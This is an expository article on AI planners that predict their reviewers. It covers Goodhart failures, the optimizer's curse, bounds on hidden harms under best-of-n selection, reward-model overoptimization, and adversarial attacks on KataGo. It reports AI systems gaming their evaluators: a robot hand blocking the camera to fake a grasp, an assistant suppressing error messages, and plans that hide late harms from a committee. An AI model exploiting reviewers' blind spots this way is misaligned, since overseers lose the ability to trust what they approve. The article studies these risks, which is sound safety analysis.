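# AI Planners That Model Their Reviewers and Target the Gaps in Review

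## What does it mean for a planner to model its reviewer?

An AI planner is a system that works out and proposes a course of action, such as a building programme or a series of changes to a computer network. Organisations that use such systems often have a person, a committee or another program review each plan and decide whether it may go ahead. Review can catch mistakes, but it also selects for plans that the reviewer will approve. A planner can produce such plans by generating candidates without considering the reviewer and keeping whichever scores best, or by predicting the reviewer's decision and designing plans around that prediction.

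Small versions of this arrangement already exist in software. abi-core's *Plan Confirmation*, a guide for programmers who build AI agents, describes a checkpoint at which the agent shows its plan and the user approves it, rejects it or asks for changes before anything runs. The guide lists deleting files as one example of a task that calls for this checkpoint. A user can read the whole plan if it only deletes three files, but review gets harder when the plan is too large to read in full.

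### A committee with a summary and a checklist

Suppose a regional government has an AI system plan a new water supply: a reservoir, pumping stations, pipelines and the rules for running them over fifty years. The complete plan, with its simulations, fills thousands of pages. A committee judges it using a twenty-page summary and a checklist of twenty items, such as whether the plan stays within budget, whether the dam meets the engineering code and whether neighbouring farms keep their water. Each item is marked pass or fail, and the committee approves any plan that passes at least eighteen.

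Suppose one such plan lowers the water table so slowly that the farms' wells don't run dry until the twelfth year. The summary shows a simulation of the first five years, when the wells are still fine. The committee passes nineteen items, for a score of 0.95, and the plan goes ahead. If the members had known about the twelfth year, they would have failed three more items, for a score of 0.80, and rejected the plan.

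The higher figure is the approval the plan receives. The lower one is its true value, which here means only the score the same committee would give if it knew all the consequences. A committee can also have bad priorities, which more information would not fix, but that is a different problem from being mistaken about what a plan will do.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give this split a formal shape. Their evaluator never sees the full state of the world, only observations of it. From the observations it forms a belief about what happened, and it judges the system by the return (the total reward over a whole episode) that it expects under that belief. Write $G$ for the true return and $G_{obs}$ for the return as it appears to the evaluator. The overestimation error is then

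$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G),$$

and a matching underestimation error covers cases that look worse than they are. The committee's overestimation error on the water plan is 0.15. Its position is somewhat worse than that of the evaluator in the formal model, who judges behaviour that has already taken place, while the committee must forecast.

The same analysis also shows that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the behaviour, and reasoned perfectly about how the world works, apparent and true return would agree on average. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, but it shows that part of the committee's error comes from not knowing how the planner arrives at its plans. Members who knew that the system tends to favour designs with late damage could mark those designs down without seeing a groundwater model.

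An evaluator is anything that judges a plan or an output and approves or scores it. A reviewer is a human evaluator who approves or rejects plans, and a grader is an automated evaluator that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. A blind spot is a class of plans that the evaluator scores higher than it would if it knew their consequences. For example, the committee has a blind spot for plans that start damaging groundwater after year five. A concealed harm is a harm in an approved plan that the evaluator did not notice. If the committee members foresee the damage and approve the plan anyway, the harm is not concealed, even if it is grave. A plan with a concealed harm may still be good enough on balance that the committee would have approved it with full knowledge.

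None of these definitions mentions intent. Nobody hid the wells in the water plan; five years may simply have been the simulation's default length. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a real case of the same kind. People watching through a camera judged a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to them. It learned this because that hand position had earned good marks, and it had no notion of a judge to fool. Lang and colleagues construct a similar example with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or suppressed the message from a failed installation. If users assume the best when they see no error, training on their feedback teaches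 the assistant to suppress errors.

### From blind search to prediction

Blind search is at one end of a range of planners. It generates candidates without any model of the evaluator, then keeps the one that scores highest. In its simplest version, best-of-n, it samples a set number of candidates, n. For the water supply, the system might draft two hundred plans from engineering principles alone, with no information about the committee, while the committee's staff run the checklist on each. The committee's errors still influence which plan wins, because the checklist may have scored that plan highest by mistake.

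The evaluator-aware planner, at the other end, predicts the evaluator's judgement and uses that prediction while designing the plan. It might predict that the members will pass the item on neighbouring farms whenever they see a flat five-year chart. That forecast can then affect which aquifer the design draws on, how long the simulation runs and what comes first in the summary. With the same forecast, a planner could put the twelfth-year damage on page one because it expects the committee to miss it otherwise, or it could favour designs whose damage arrives late.

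One reason to build this kind of planner is that human reviewers can't evaluate enough plans. A committee that meets once a month cannot score two hundred drafts, let alone every half-formed idea that went into them. *Act-based approval-directed agents*, an essay on AI systems that do only what their supervisors would approve of, estimates that a powerful system would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, so a learned substitute has to stand in for the human. The essay identifies two problems with this. The substitute may judge plans differently from the person it imitates, and it shares that person's ignorance, so it has no sound basis for judging a plan built on ideas the person has never met. A model of the committee will therefore reproduce the members' blind spots even if it is accurate, and will add new ones if it isn't.

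The essay also distinguishes two ways a planner can use an evaluation, and credits the distinction to Abram Demski. One kind of agent tries to bring about a high evaluation in the future, which a plan to deceive or manipulate the human would help it do. Another kind evaluates each plan by the human's current judgement, or a stand-in for it, and rejects the plan to deceive because the human would now object to it. In the committee's case, "modelling the reviewer" can therefore mean at least two things: predicting how the members will vote after reading the summary, or predicting what they would say about the whole plan, including the choice of what to leave out of the summary. The two predictions give opposite answers for the water plan.

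### Training on approval

Much of the practical interest lies between the two ends, in systems that learn from approval. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, took the reward from human judgement, using a method that OpenAI described as a loop of three steps. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the loop repeats with new clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which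 took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through some 70 hours of simulated practice. The person saw only a small part of that practice, and the reward model's predictions of their judgement supplied the reward for the rest. The training process therefore already included a model of the evaluator, but that model was separate from the policy.

Developers of language models now draw rewards from several sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, answers that a program can check (mostly in mathematics and coding) and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another language model applies to each response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward for a response $y$ to a request $x$ as a weighted sum,

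$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ the score on it and $w_k$ its weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights and a plain pass or fail, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that the response meets. The water committee computes its score in exactly this way. Shan and Shao observe that pass-or-fail checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and they interpret the exploitation of a rubric as overfitting, that is, as fitting too closely to one brittle estimate of what matters. The committee's twenty items are also just one estimate of what its members care about.

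Approval differs from a reward for results. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discussed a training method that adds the two together. One reward is based mostly on the outcome, and the approval reward is based on how much sense an intermediate step makes in the long term. The committee can give only approval, because it votes before the first pipe is laid and it will be twelve years before the wells show whether the vote was right.

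Suppose developers train a policy on thousands of such votes. It may learn to draft summaries with flat five-year charts because such drafts scored well. This habit would reflect a fact about the committee, even though the policy would not represent the committee at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes this possibility for coding models. A model can exploit a flaw in its scoring through a narrow learned habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about the reward process. The paper reserves the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

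A single plan often does not reveal which of these produced it, but the difference should appear when the evaluator changes. If the committee announces that it now wants fifty-year simulations, a planner with a working model of the committee can adjust as soon as it learns this, whereas a planner acting from habit will continue as before until further training removes the habit.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

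Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic set-up, which is close to the committee's, a regulator cannot observe its goal $G$ directly, so it relies on a measure $M$ and permits whatever scores above a threshold.

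| Failure | How the measure breaks | The committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise | The top-scoring plan of two hundred is probably one that the members happened to overrate |
| Extremal | At extreme values the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds | The checklist worked for ordinary reservoirs, and the top-scoring plan is for one ten times larger |
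| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal | Careful teams used to attach long risk appendices, and now every plan has one, careful or not |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the regulator's reliance on the measure | A planner with an aim of its own picks, from the plans that serve it, those that the checklist overrates |

Regressional and extremal failure require only selection, so blind search is exposed to both. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional kind by far the most benign, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet even though its score is too high. With extremal failure, that option may no longer be the best bet. The post gives the example of basketball, where height helps, yet the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*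 treats both as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid, but grants that the regressional effect is unavoidable under unconstrained optimization. The committee can therefore decide how hard to select on its checklist results, even though it cannot get rid of the noise in the checklist.

Causal failure occurs only when someone acts on the measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that it disappears when one samples high-scoring cases without doing anything to produce the score. A planner that designs its plans to satisfy the checklist is acting to produce the score, whether it does so through trained habit or explicit prediction.

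*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically. The writer has since largely dropped the second objection. The breadth matters for planners under review because Manheim and Garrabrant include two different situations in the category. In one, the agent already has its own goal and chooses its options knowing how the regulator will select among them. In the other, which they call a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem with an incentive. Formally, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

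Approval training looks much like the cobra case, since it rewards the committee's score. But rewarding the score may not make it the system's goal. Alex Turner calls an agent whose goal is a high evaluation a "grader-optimizer", and researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce one.

This leaves two questions about the water committee and its planner. The first is when seeking approval becomes working against the reviewer. That may require an aim the members would reject, or it may be enough for the planner to predict their votes well and search for the highest score. The second is how common concealed harms are among the plans the committee approves, written $P(\text{concealed harm} \mid \text{approved})$. Answering one does not answer the other. A wide enough blind search could fill the approved list with dry wells even if no part of the system worked against the committee,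 and a planner that predicted the committee's oversights in order to point them out would make concealed harms rarer.

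## How often does blind search pick a plan with a hidden harm?

The share of approved plans that contain a hidden harm is easier to estimate for blind search, because nothing in the search responds to the evaluator. That share depends on how often the generator produces a plan whose harm the evaluator would miss, how many candidates compete, and how much missing the harm raises a plan's score.

### The optimizer's curse

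Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, $U_i = V_i + X_i$, and the error averages zero for every plan. The committee is then right on average about any plan picked in advance, but it tends to overrate the plan that scores highest. This is the regressional failure of Goodhart's law. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

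Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $a$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

$$U_a - V_a \;\ge\; U_a - V_b \;\ge\; U_b - V_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $a$, and the second because $a$ scored at least as high as $b$. The errors do not affect which plan is $b$, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, therefore averages zero or more.

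The overestimate can be large. For options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculate an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.75 for two hundred. Suppose the water committee's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is one checklist item, and all two hundred drafts have a true value of 0.80. The pass mark is 0.90, so the committee would reject every draft if it knew all the consequences. But the top draft will score about 0.94 on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one draft will pass (treating the score as continuous).

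Equal true values are the worst case, since real differences in quality help the best plan win on merit. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, but the figures they published in 2006 were wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the overestimate shrinks more slowly with distance than the original paper reported. With options one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

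Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores back towards the average. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. And if the same prior and the same amount of noise apply to all of the committee's drafts, the scores shrink in proportion and the same draft still ranks first. The committee just expects less from it, though its lower score might now miss the pass mark.

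An inflated score may not conceal a harm, because the error may concern something harmless. A blind spot also breaks the proof's assumption that errors average zero. Smith and Winkler note that errors shared across options reduce the disappointment. An oversight that raised every draft's score equally would not change the ranking, but a blind spot raises some drafts above others.

### Counting the harmful candidates

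Let $p$ be the share of the generator's plans that carry a harm the committee would miss. If the system draws $n$ candidates independently, the chance that none of them carries one is $(1-p)^n$. The search can only select such a plan if at least one is in the pool, so

$$P(\text{the selected plan carries a concealed harm}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

The last step holds even if the draws are not independent, because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The proof makes no assumptions about the evaluator, so the bound holds however poor the committee's judgement is, provided the candidates come from a source that takes no account of the committee. A planner that designs plans to exploit the committee's oversights would change $p$.

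The selected plan reaches the first bound when plans with missed harms outscore all others. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, the worst case looks like this:

| Candidates, $n$ | $np$ | Chance of selecting a concealed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016 | 0.16% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Blind search is certain to keep hidden harms rare only while $np$ is small. When $np$ is larger, the chance of picking a harmful plan depends on how much the missed harm raises a plan's score. If harmful and harmless plans draw their scores from the same distribution, the chance stays at $p$ however many candidates there are. With 1,000 candidates and normally distributed scores, a missed harm that adds one standard deviation to the score raises the chance from 0.01% to roughly 0.17%, and one that adds three standard deviations raises it to about 4%.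 The water plan with the late damage gained three checklist items, which is three standard deviations if the standard deviation is one item.

The bound applies to winning plans, but what matters is the share of approved plans that have a hidden harm. If the committee rejects most winners, that share may be much larger than the share among winners, because the bound becomes $np$ divided by the approval rate. With 1,000 candidates and one approval in every ten rounds, the bound no longer rules out anything.

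The other difficulty is that nobody knows $p$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, investigators would have to work out the full consequences of about 30,000 randomly drawn plans and find no missed harm in any of them. A committee that relies on twenty-page summaries probably couldn't do this.

### What the distance from the base distribution measures

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves a system's output away from the base distribution, the distribution from which the generator draws. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible plan, one asks how many times likelier selection has made it, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages over the plans that selection actually produces. For best-of-n the result is

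$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from describing each plan by the share $u$ of the generator's output that it outscores. This share is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$ draws. Averaging $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over that density gives the formula, in nats because the logarithm is natural. Sixteen candidates give 1.8 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and 100,000 give only 10.5.

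The derivation assumes that no two plans tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for generators with between 10 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. The exact divergence levels off, while the formula's value keeps growing. With ten possible outputs, for example, the divergence cannot increase once the search finds the best one every time.

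The divergence is a poor guide to hidden harms because it is an average. The density $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so selection makes no class of plans more than $n$ times likelier, which is the $np$ bound again. But a rare class can grow by nearly that whole factor without much effect on the average. In the worst case above, 1,000 candidates raise the harmful share from 0.01% to 9.5% at a distance of 5.9 nats, and the distance would be the same if the harmful share had not changed. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of candidates, limit the ratio directly.)

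### When the error has a heavy tail

Stronger selection also favours plans that really are better. Whether this benefit lasts at high scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

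Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work with the same sum of value and error, $U = V + X$, and ask what true value to expect from a plan whose score clears a threshold $t$ as the threshold rises. The committee's pass mark is a rule of this kind, and taking the best of ever more candidates has a similar effect. They assume that value and error are independent. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit,

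$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t] = \infty,$$

so selection keeps buying value however far it goes. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

and extreme selection does no better than picking a plan at random. Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

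The difference comes from how a plan is most likely to reach a very high score. With normal errors, a huge error is so improbable that a high score usually combines a good plan with a moderately lucky error. If value and error are both normal with the same spread, half of each extra point of score reflects real value, on average. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary plan and one huge error. Suppose the committee ranked plans by estimated benefit in money, and one estimate in several thousand had a misplaced decimal point. The ranking would probably work for two hundred drafts, but with a million, the top of the list would be filled with plans whose estimates had misplaced decimal points.

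Kwa and colleagues also show that staying close to the base distribution does not solve the problem. If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing extreme outputs very occasionally and otherwise behaving as before. A bounded score prevents this, and the water checklist is bounded because no plan can score above 1. But a bounded score also limits how much extreme outcomes can count. Their example is a trading system with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. On the committee's checklist, a dry well and a dam failure could each count as a single failed item.

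To check whether real graders have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text, and a targeted search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains. This suggests light tails, although sampling gives little evidence about the extreme end of a distribution.

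But light tails help only if error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that the committee judges very good and very bad plans exactly but is erratic about plans within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost every plan with an extremely high score will be a middling one that it misjudged. The paper says that the true value of the selected plans approaches the average as selection gets stronger. Its own numbers imply a limit one standard deviation above the average, but either way further selection stops helping. Blind spots also make error and value dependent, because a missed harm both lowers a plan's true value and creates the error, so the theorem's reassuring result for light tails doesn't cover them.

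### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure affects what the score is meant to measure. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model's responses against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

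The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial model, the gold scores fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where selection has used up all the gain. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it at up to $n$ = 60,000, so the fit at high $n$ was a real prediction.

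Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization and did not overoptimize more. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, because each training step starts from the already changed model. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores, then peaked at a higher gold score.

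Normally distributed, independent noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial failure because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

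The experiment also treats the gold model as always right. In the committee's terms, it measures how a learned stand-in diverges from the members' own judgement, and it counts harms that the members miss as good results. The paper acknowledges that labels can differ from what people actually want. Its curves show that selecting harder eventually makes the stand-in's own errors worse, but they give no estimate of concealed harms.

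### Language models as the selector

Later work has kept the rise and fall but changed the scale. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a common trend in best-of-n and tries to prevent it by scoring more pessimistically, without retraining the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Their question was how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

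$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, more selection brings no further gain and risks a loss. Since $K$ is close to $\log n$ for best-of-n, the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiments, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, fit this closely. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fits about as well as its square root, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

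Many systems now grade candidates with a general language model instead of a specially trained reward model. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 in this role on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole set, which many teams would consider acceptable. But selecting by those scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, and found the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts produced good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

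Coarse scoring made this worse. The grader used only about twenty different values, roughly as many as the water committee's checklist allows, and two-thirds of the comparisons between candidates ended in a tie. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on matched pairs, although some of those pairs were very easy and the gains were less consistent with four candidates. Choosing at random among tied candidates gains little in quality, but it also doesn't favour plans whose harms the grader misses.

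The $np$ bound helps only if $p$ is small, and for some tasks it isn't. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small language models solve problems and then grade their own answers without a reference solution. One model, answering school mathematics in a format that deliberately left it no room to reason, got 21% of the answers right and accepted 65% of its wrong ones. About half of all candidates were therefore wrong answers that the grader would pass. With $p$ near one half, the bound is useless from the second candidate on. When another small model wrote programs with normal reasoning, that share was 31%. Zhou found that selecting among samples was enough to reproduce the failure in code and competition mathematics, with no training against the grader. The problem was much smaller where the models were usually right, since they made fewer errors to accept.

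Adding graders lowers $p$ by less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Zhou's panel of three models from different developers accepted an answer only when all three agreed. Before any training against a grader, the panel still accepted 44% of the wrong school-mathematics answers. Independent mistakes would have given 24%, based on the models' individual error rates.

Choosing among a few candidates can still improve results when the grader is capable. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight actions at each step of a long computer task while a second, stronger model chose which to carry out. Accuracy rose by 5–10% on the benchmark's own tests, which the choosing model did not control. The agents also followed instructions more closely and repeated failed commands less often.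 The arithmetic favours blind search when, as in this study, each choice has few candidates and the selector is better at the task than the generator.

However, the bound grows over a long task. An agent that takes fifty steps with eight candidates per step draws 400 actions. If 1 in 10,000 actions carries a harm that the selector would miss, the chance of carrying out at least one such action could be almost 4%, compared with less than 0.1% at any single step.

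## What does a model of the evaluator add to search?

Blind search provides no information about the evaluator until the scores come in, so the water committee's staff have to score every draft. An evaluator-aware planner can do most of the searching before the committee sees anything. It predicts the score each plan would get, searches for a plan with a high predicted score, and submits only the best one or few.

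The planner can predict the committee's verdicts from past ones. Ten years of minutes would show which plans passed and which checklist items the others failed. The checklist also helps, because it lists what the members look for. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people judge documents, so a planner built on one could make a fair guess at the committee's reactions before the first vote.

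The committee's verdicts don't record which approvals were mistakes, so a planner that predicts verdicts can exploit a blind spot without representing it as one. If flat five-year charts predict a pass on neighbouring farms, a search for predicted passes will favour designs that produce them, whether or not the planner also predicts the dry wells. A planner that predicts both the vote and the wells can tell a deserved pass from a mistaken one.

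### Knowledge in place of sampling

The worst case for blind search assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the generator's plans carried a harm that the committee would miss. Suppose that a planner's model of the committee raises this share, $p$, to 1 in 5. The figure is invented, but it shows how much depends on $p$:

| Share of candidates with a missed harm, $p$ | One candidate | Sixteen candidates |
|---|---|---|
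| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 97% |

The last figure is $1-(1-\tfrac{1}{5})^{16}$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, blind search would need about 2,200 candidates to reach 20% and about 36,000 to reach 97%. The planner may do all of its selection before it submits anything, so a committee that receives a single plan might wrongly think that hardly any selection has taken place.

The $np$ bound still holds. It is 0.2 for one candidate and 3.2 for sixteen, which is useless because it exceeds 1. But $p$ now depends on how well the planner predicts the committee, how hard it searches and what it searches for, so it is no longer a fixed property of the generator. If investigators measure $p$ on last year's plans, the result may be out of date, because the planner has since learned from another year of votes.

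As with blind search, the share of approved plans with a concealed harm can be higher than this 20%. If the committee approves every plan with a concealed harm but only half of the others, a third of the approved plans have one.

A planner could reach 1 in 5 by drafting plans blindly and filtering them by predicted score. The $np$ bound would then apply to the private drafts, so the planner would need at least 2,000 of them. That may take little compute, and the committee would still see only one plan.

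A planner that uses the prediction while designing a plan can need far fewer drafts than blind search. Suppose a plan consists of four decisions with ten options each, and only one of the 10,000 combinations has a harm that the committee misses, and that one gets the highest score. Blind search would probably go through thousands of plans before finding it. If the planner can predict how each option affects the score, it only has to compare forty options. Real decisions interact, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

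But $p$ doesn't have to rise. Explaining something clearly also depends on predicting which terms the members know and which charts they tend to misread. A planner that expects them to take a five-year chart as reassurance about all fifty years can extend the chart. If it used its model this way and $p$ fell to 1 in 100,000, the chance of a concealed harm among sixteen candidates would be at most 0.016%.

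### When the prediction is wrong

The planner's model of the committee will have errors of its own. If the committee votes on one plan a month, ten years of minutes contain 120 votes, or 2,400 marks on individual items. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The settings are very different, but this suggests that a planner would have to base much of its prediction on the checklist and general knowledge of people. New members or a revised checklist would also make some old votes misleading.

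The planner can also overoptimize its own prediction. The committee's score is a plan's true value plus the committee's error, $V + X$. The planner searches on a predicted score, which adds the planner's own error, $M$:

$$\hat{U} = V + X + M.$$

If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, a plan whose predicted score lies $u$ above average has, on average,

$$V \text{ higher by } \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+\sigma_M^2}\,u \quad\text{and}\quad X \text{ higher by } \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+\sigma_M^2}\,u,$$

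where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. With equal variances, each extra point of predicted score brings a third of a point of real value and a third of a point of the committee's error. The remaining third is the planner's own mistake, which disappears when the committee votes. The planner suffers from the optimizer's curse here, and some of the plans it was most confident about will fail.

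The planner's error gives the committee only limited protection, because it shrinks both gains by the same factor. A planner with a poor model of the committee finds fewer plans that exploit the committee's mistakes but also fewer good plans, and a better model increases both. In this simple case, the ratio of the two gains depends only on the committee, through $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$.

A planner with an exact copy of the evaluator can predict its judgments without error. No planner has such a copy of a human committee, but an automated grader is a program that someone can copy.

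### An adversary with a copy of its opponent

Experiments on the board game Go come close to this case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo chooses its moves using a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from any position. This network is an evaluator, though it doesn't review plans. A class of positions that the network badly overrates is a blind spot much like the committee's.

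Strong Go programs look ahead by tree search. They try a move, then a likely reply, then an answer to that reply, and evaluate the positions they reach. The number of visits measures how much a program searches before each move. During ordinary training, a program plays against itself, so it can use its own network to predict the other side's replies.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network, the adversary, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, the search used KataGo's network to choose the reply. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights. The adversary started from random weights and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest one with more and more search.

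The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped this adversary completely by giving KataGo a rule against early passing, and repeated the attack.

The second adversary exploits a different weakness: it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for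 most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and an amateur can beat it.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate lowered it to 10%. A version with roughly half as much training won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

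In its games against KataGo with search, the second adversary predicted replies directly from KataGo's network, as if KataGo did not look ahead. It had also trained for about a million games, so its win rates don't show how much these predictions contributed. A more accurate model helped the first adversary. Against KataGo at 8 visits, it won 15.3% of games when its search treated KataGo as not looking ahead, and 87.8% when it also simulated KataGo's search. Giving the adversary more search with the less accurate model did not help. Against KataGo at 16 visits, a stronger opponent, it won only 8% of games even with the more accurate model.

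Simulating only part of KataGo's search can also help. Wang and colleagues examined five positions in which the second adversary had lost a winning game against KataGo playing at a million visits. Simulating 10 visits of KataGo's search led to the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 in all five.

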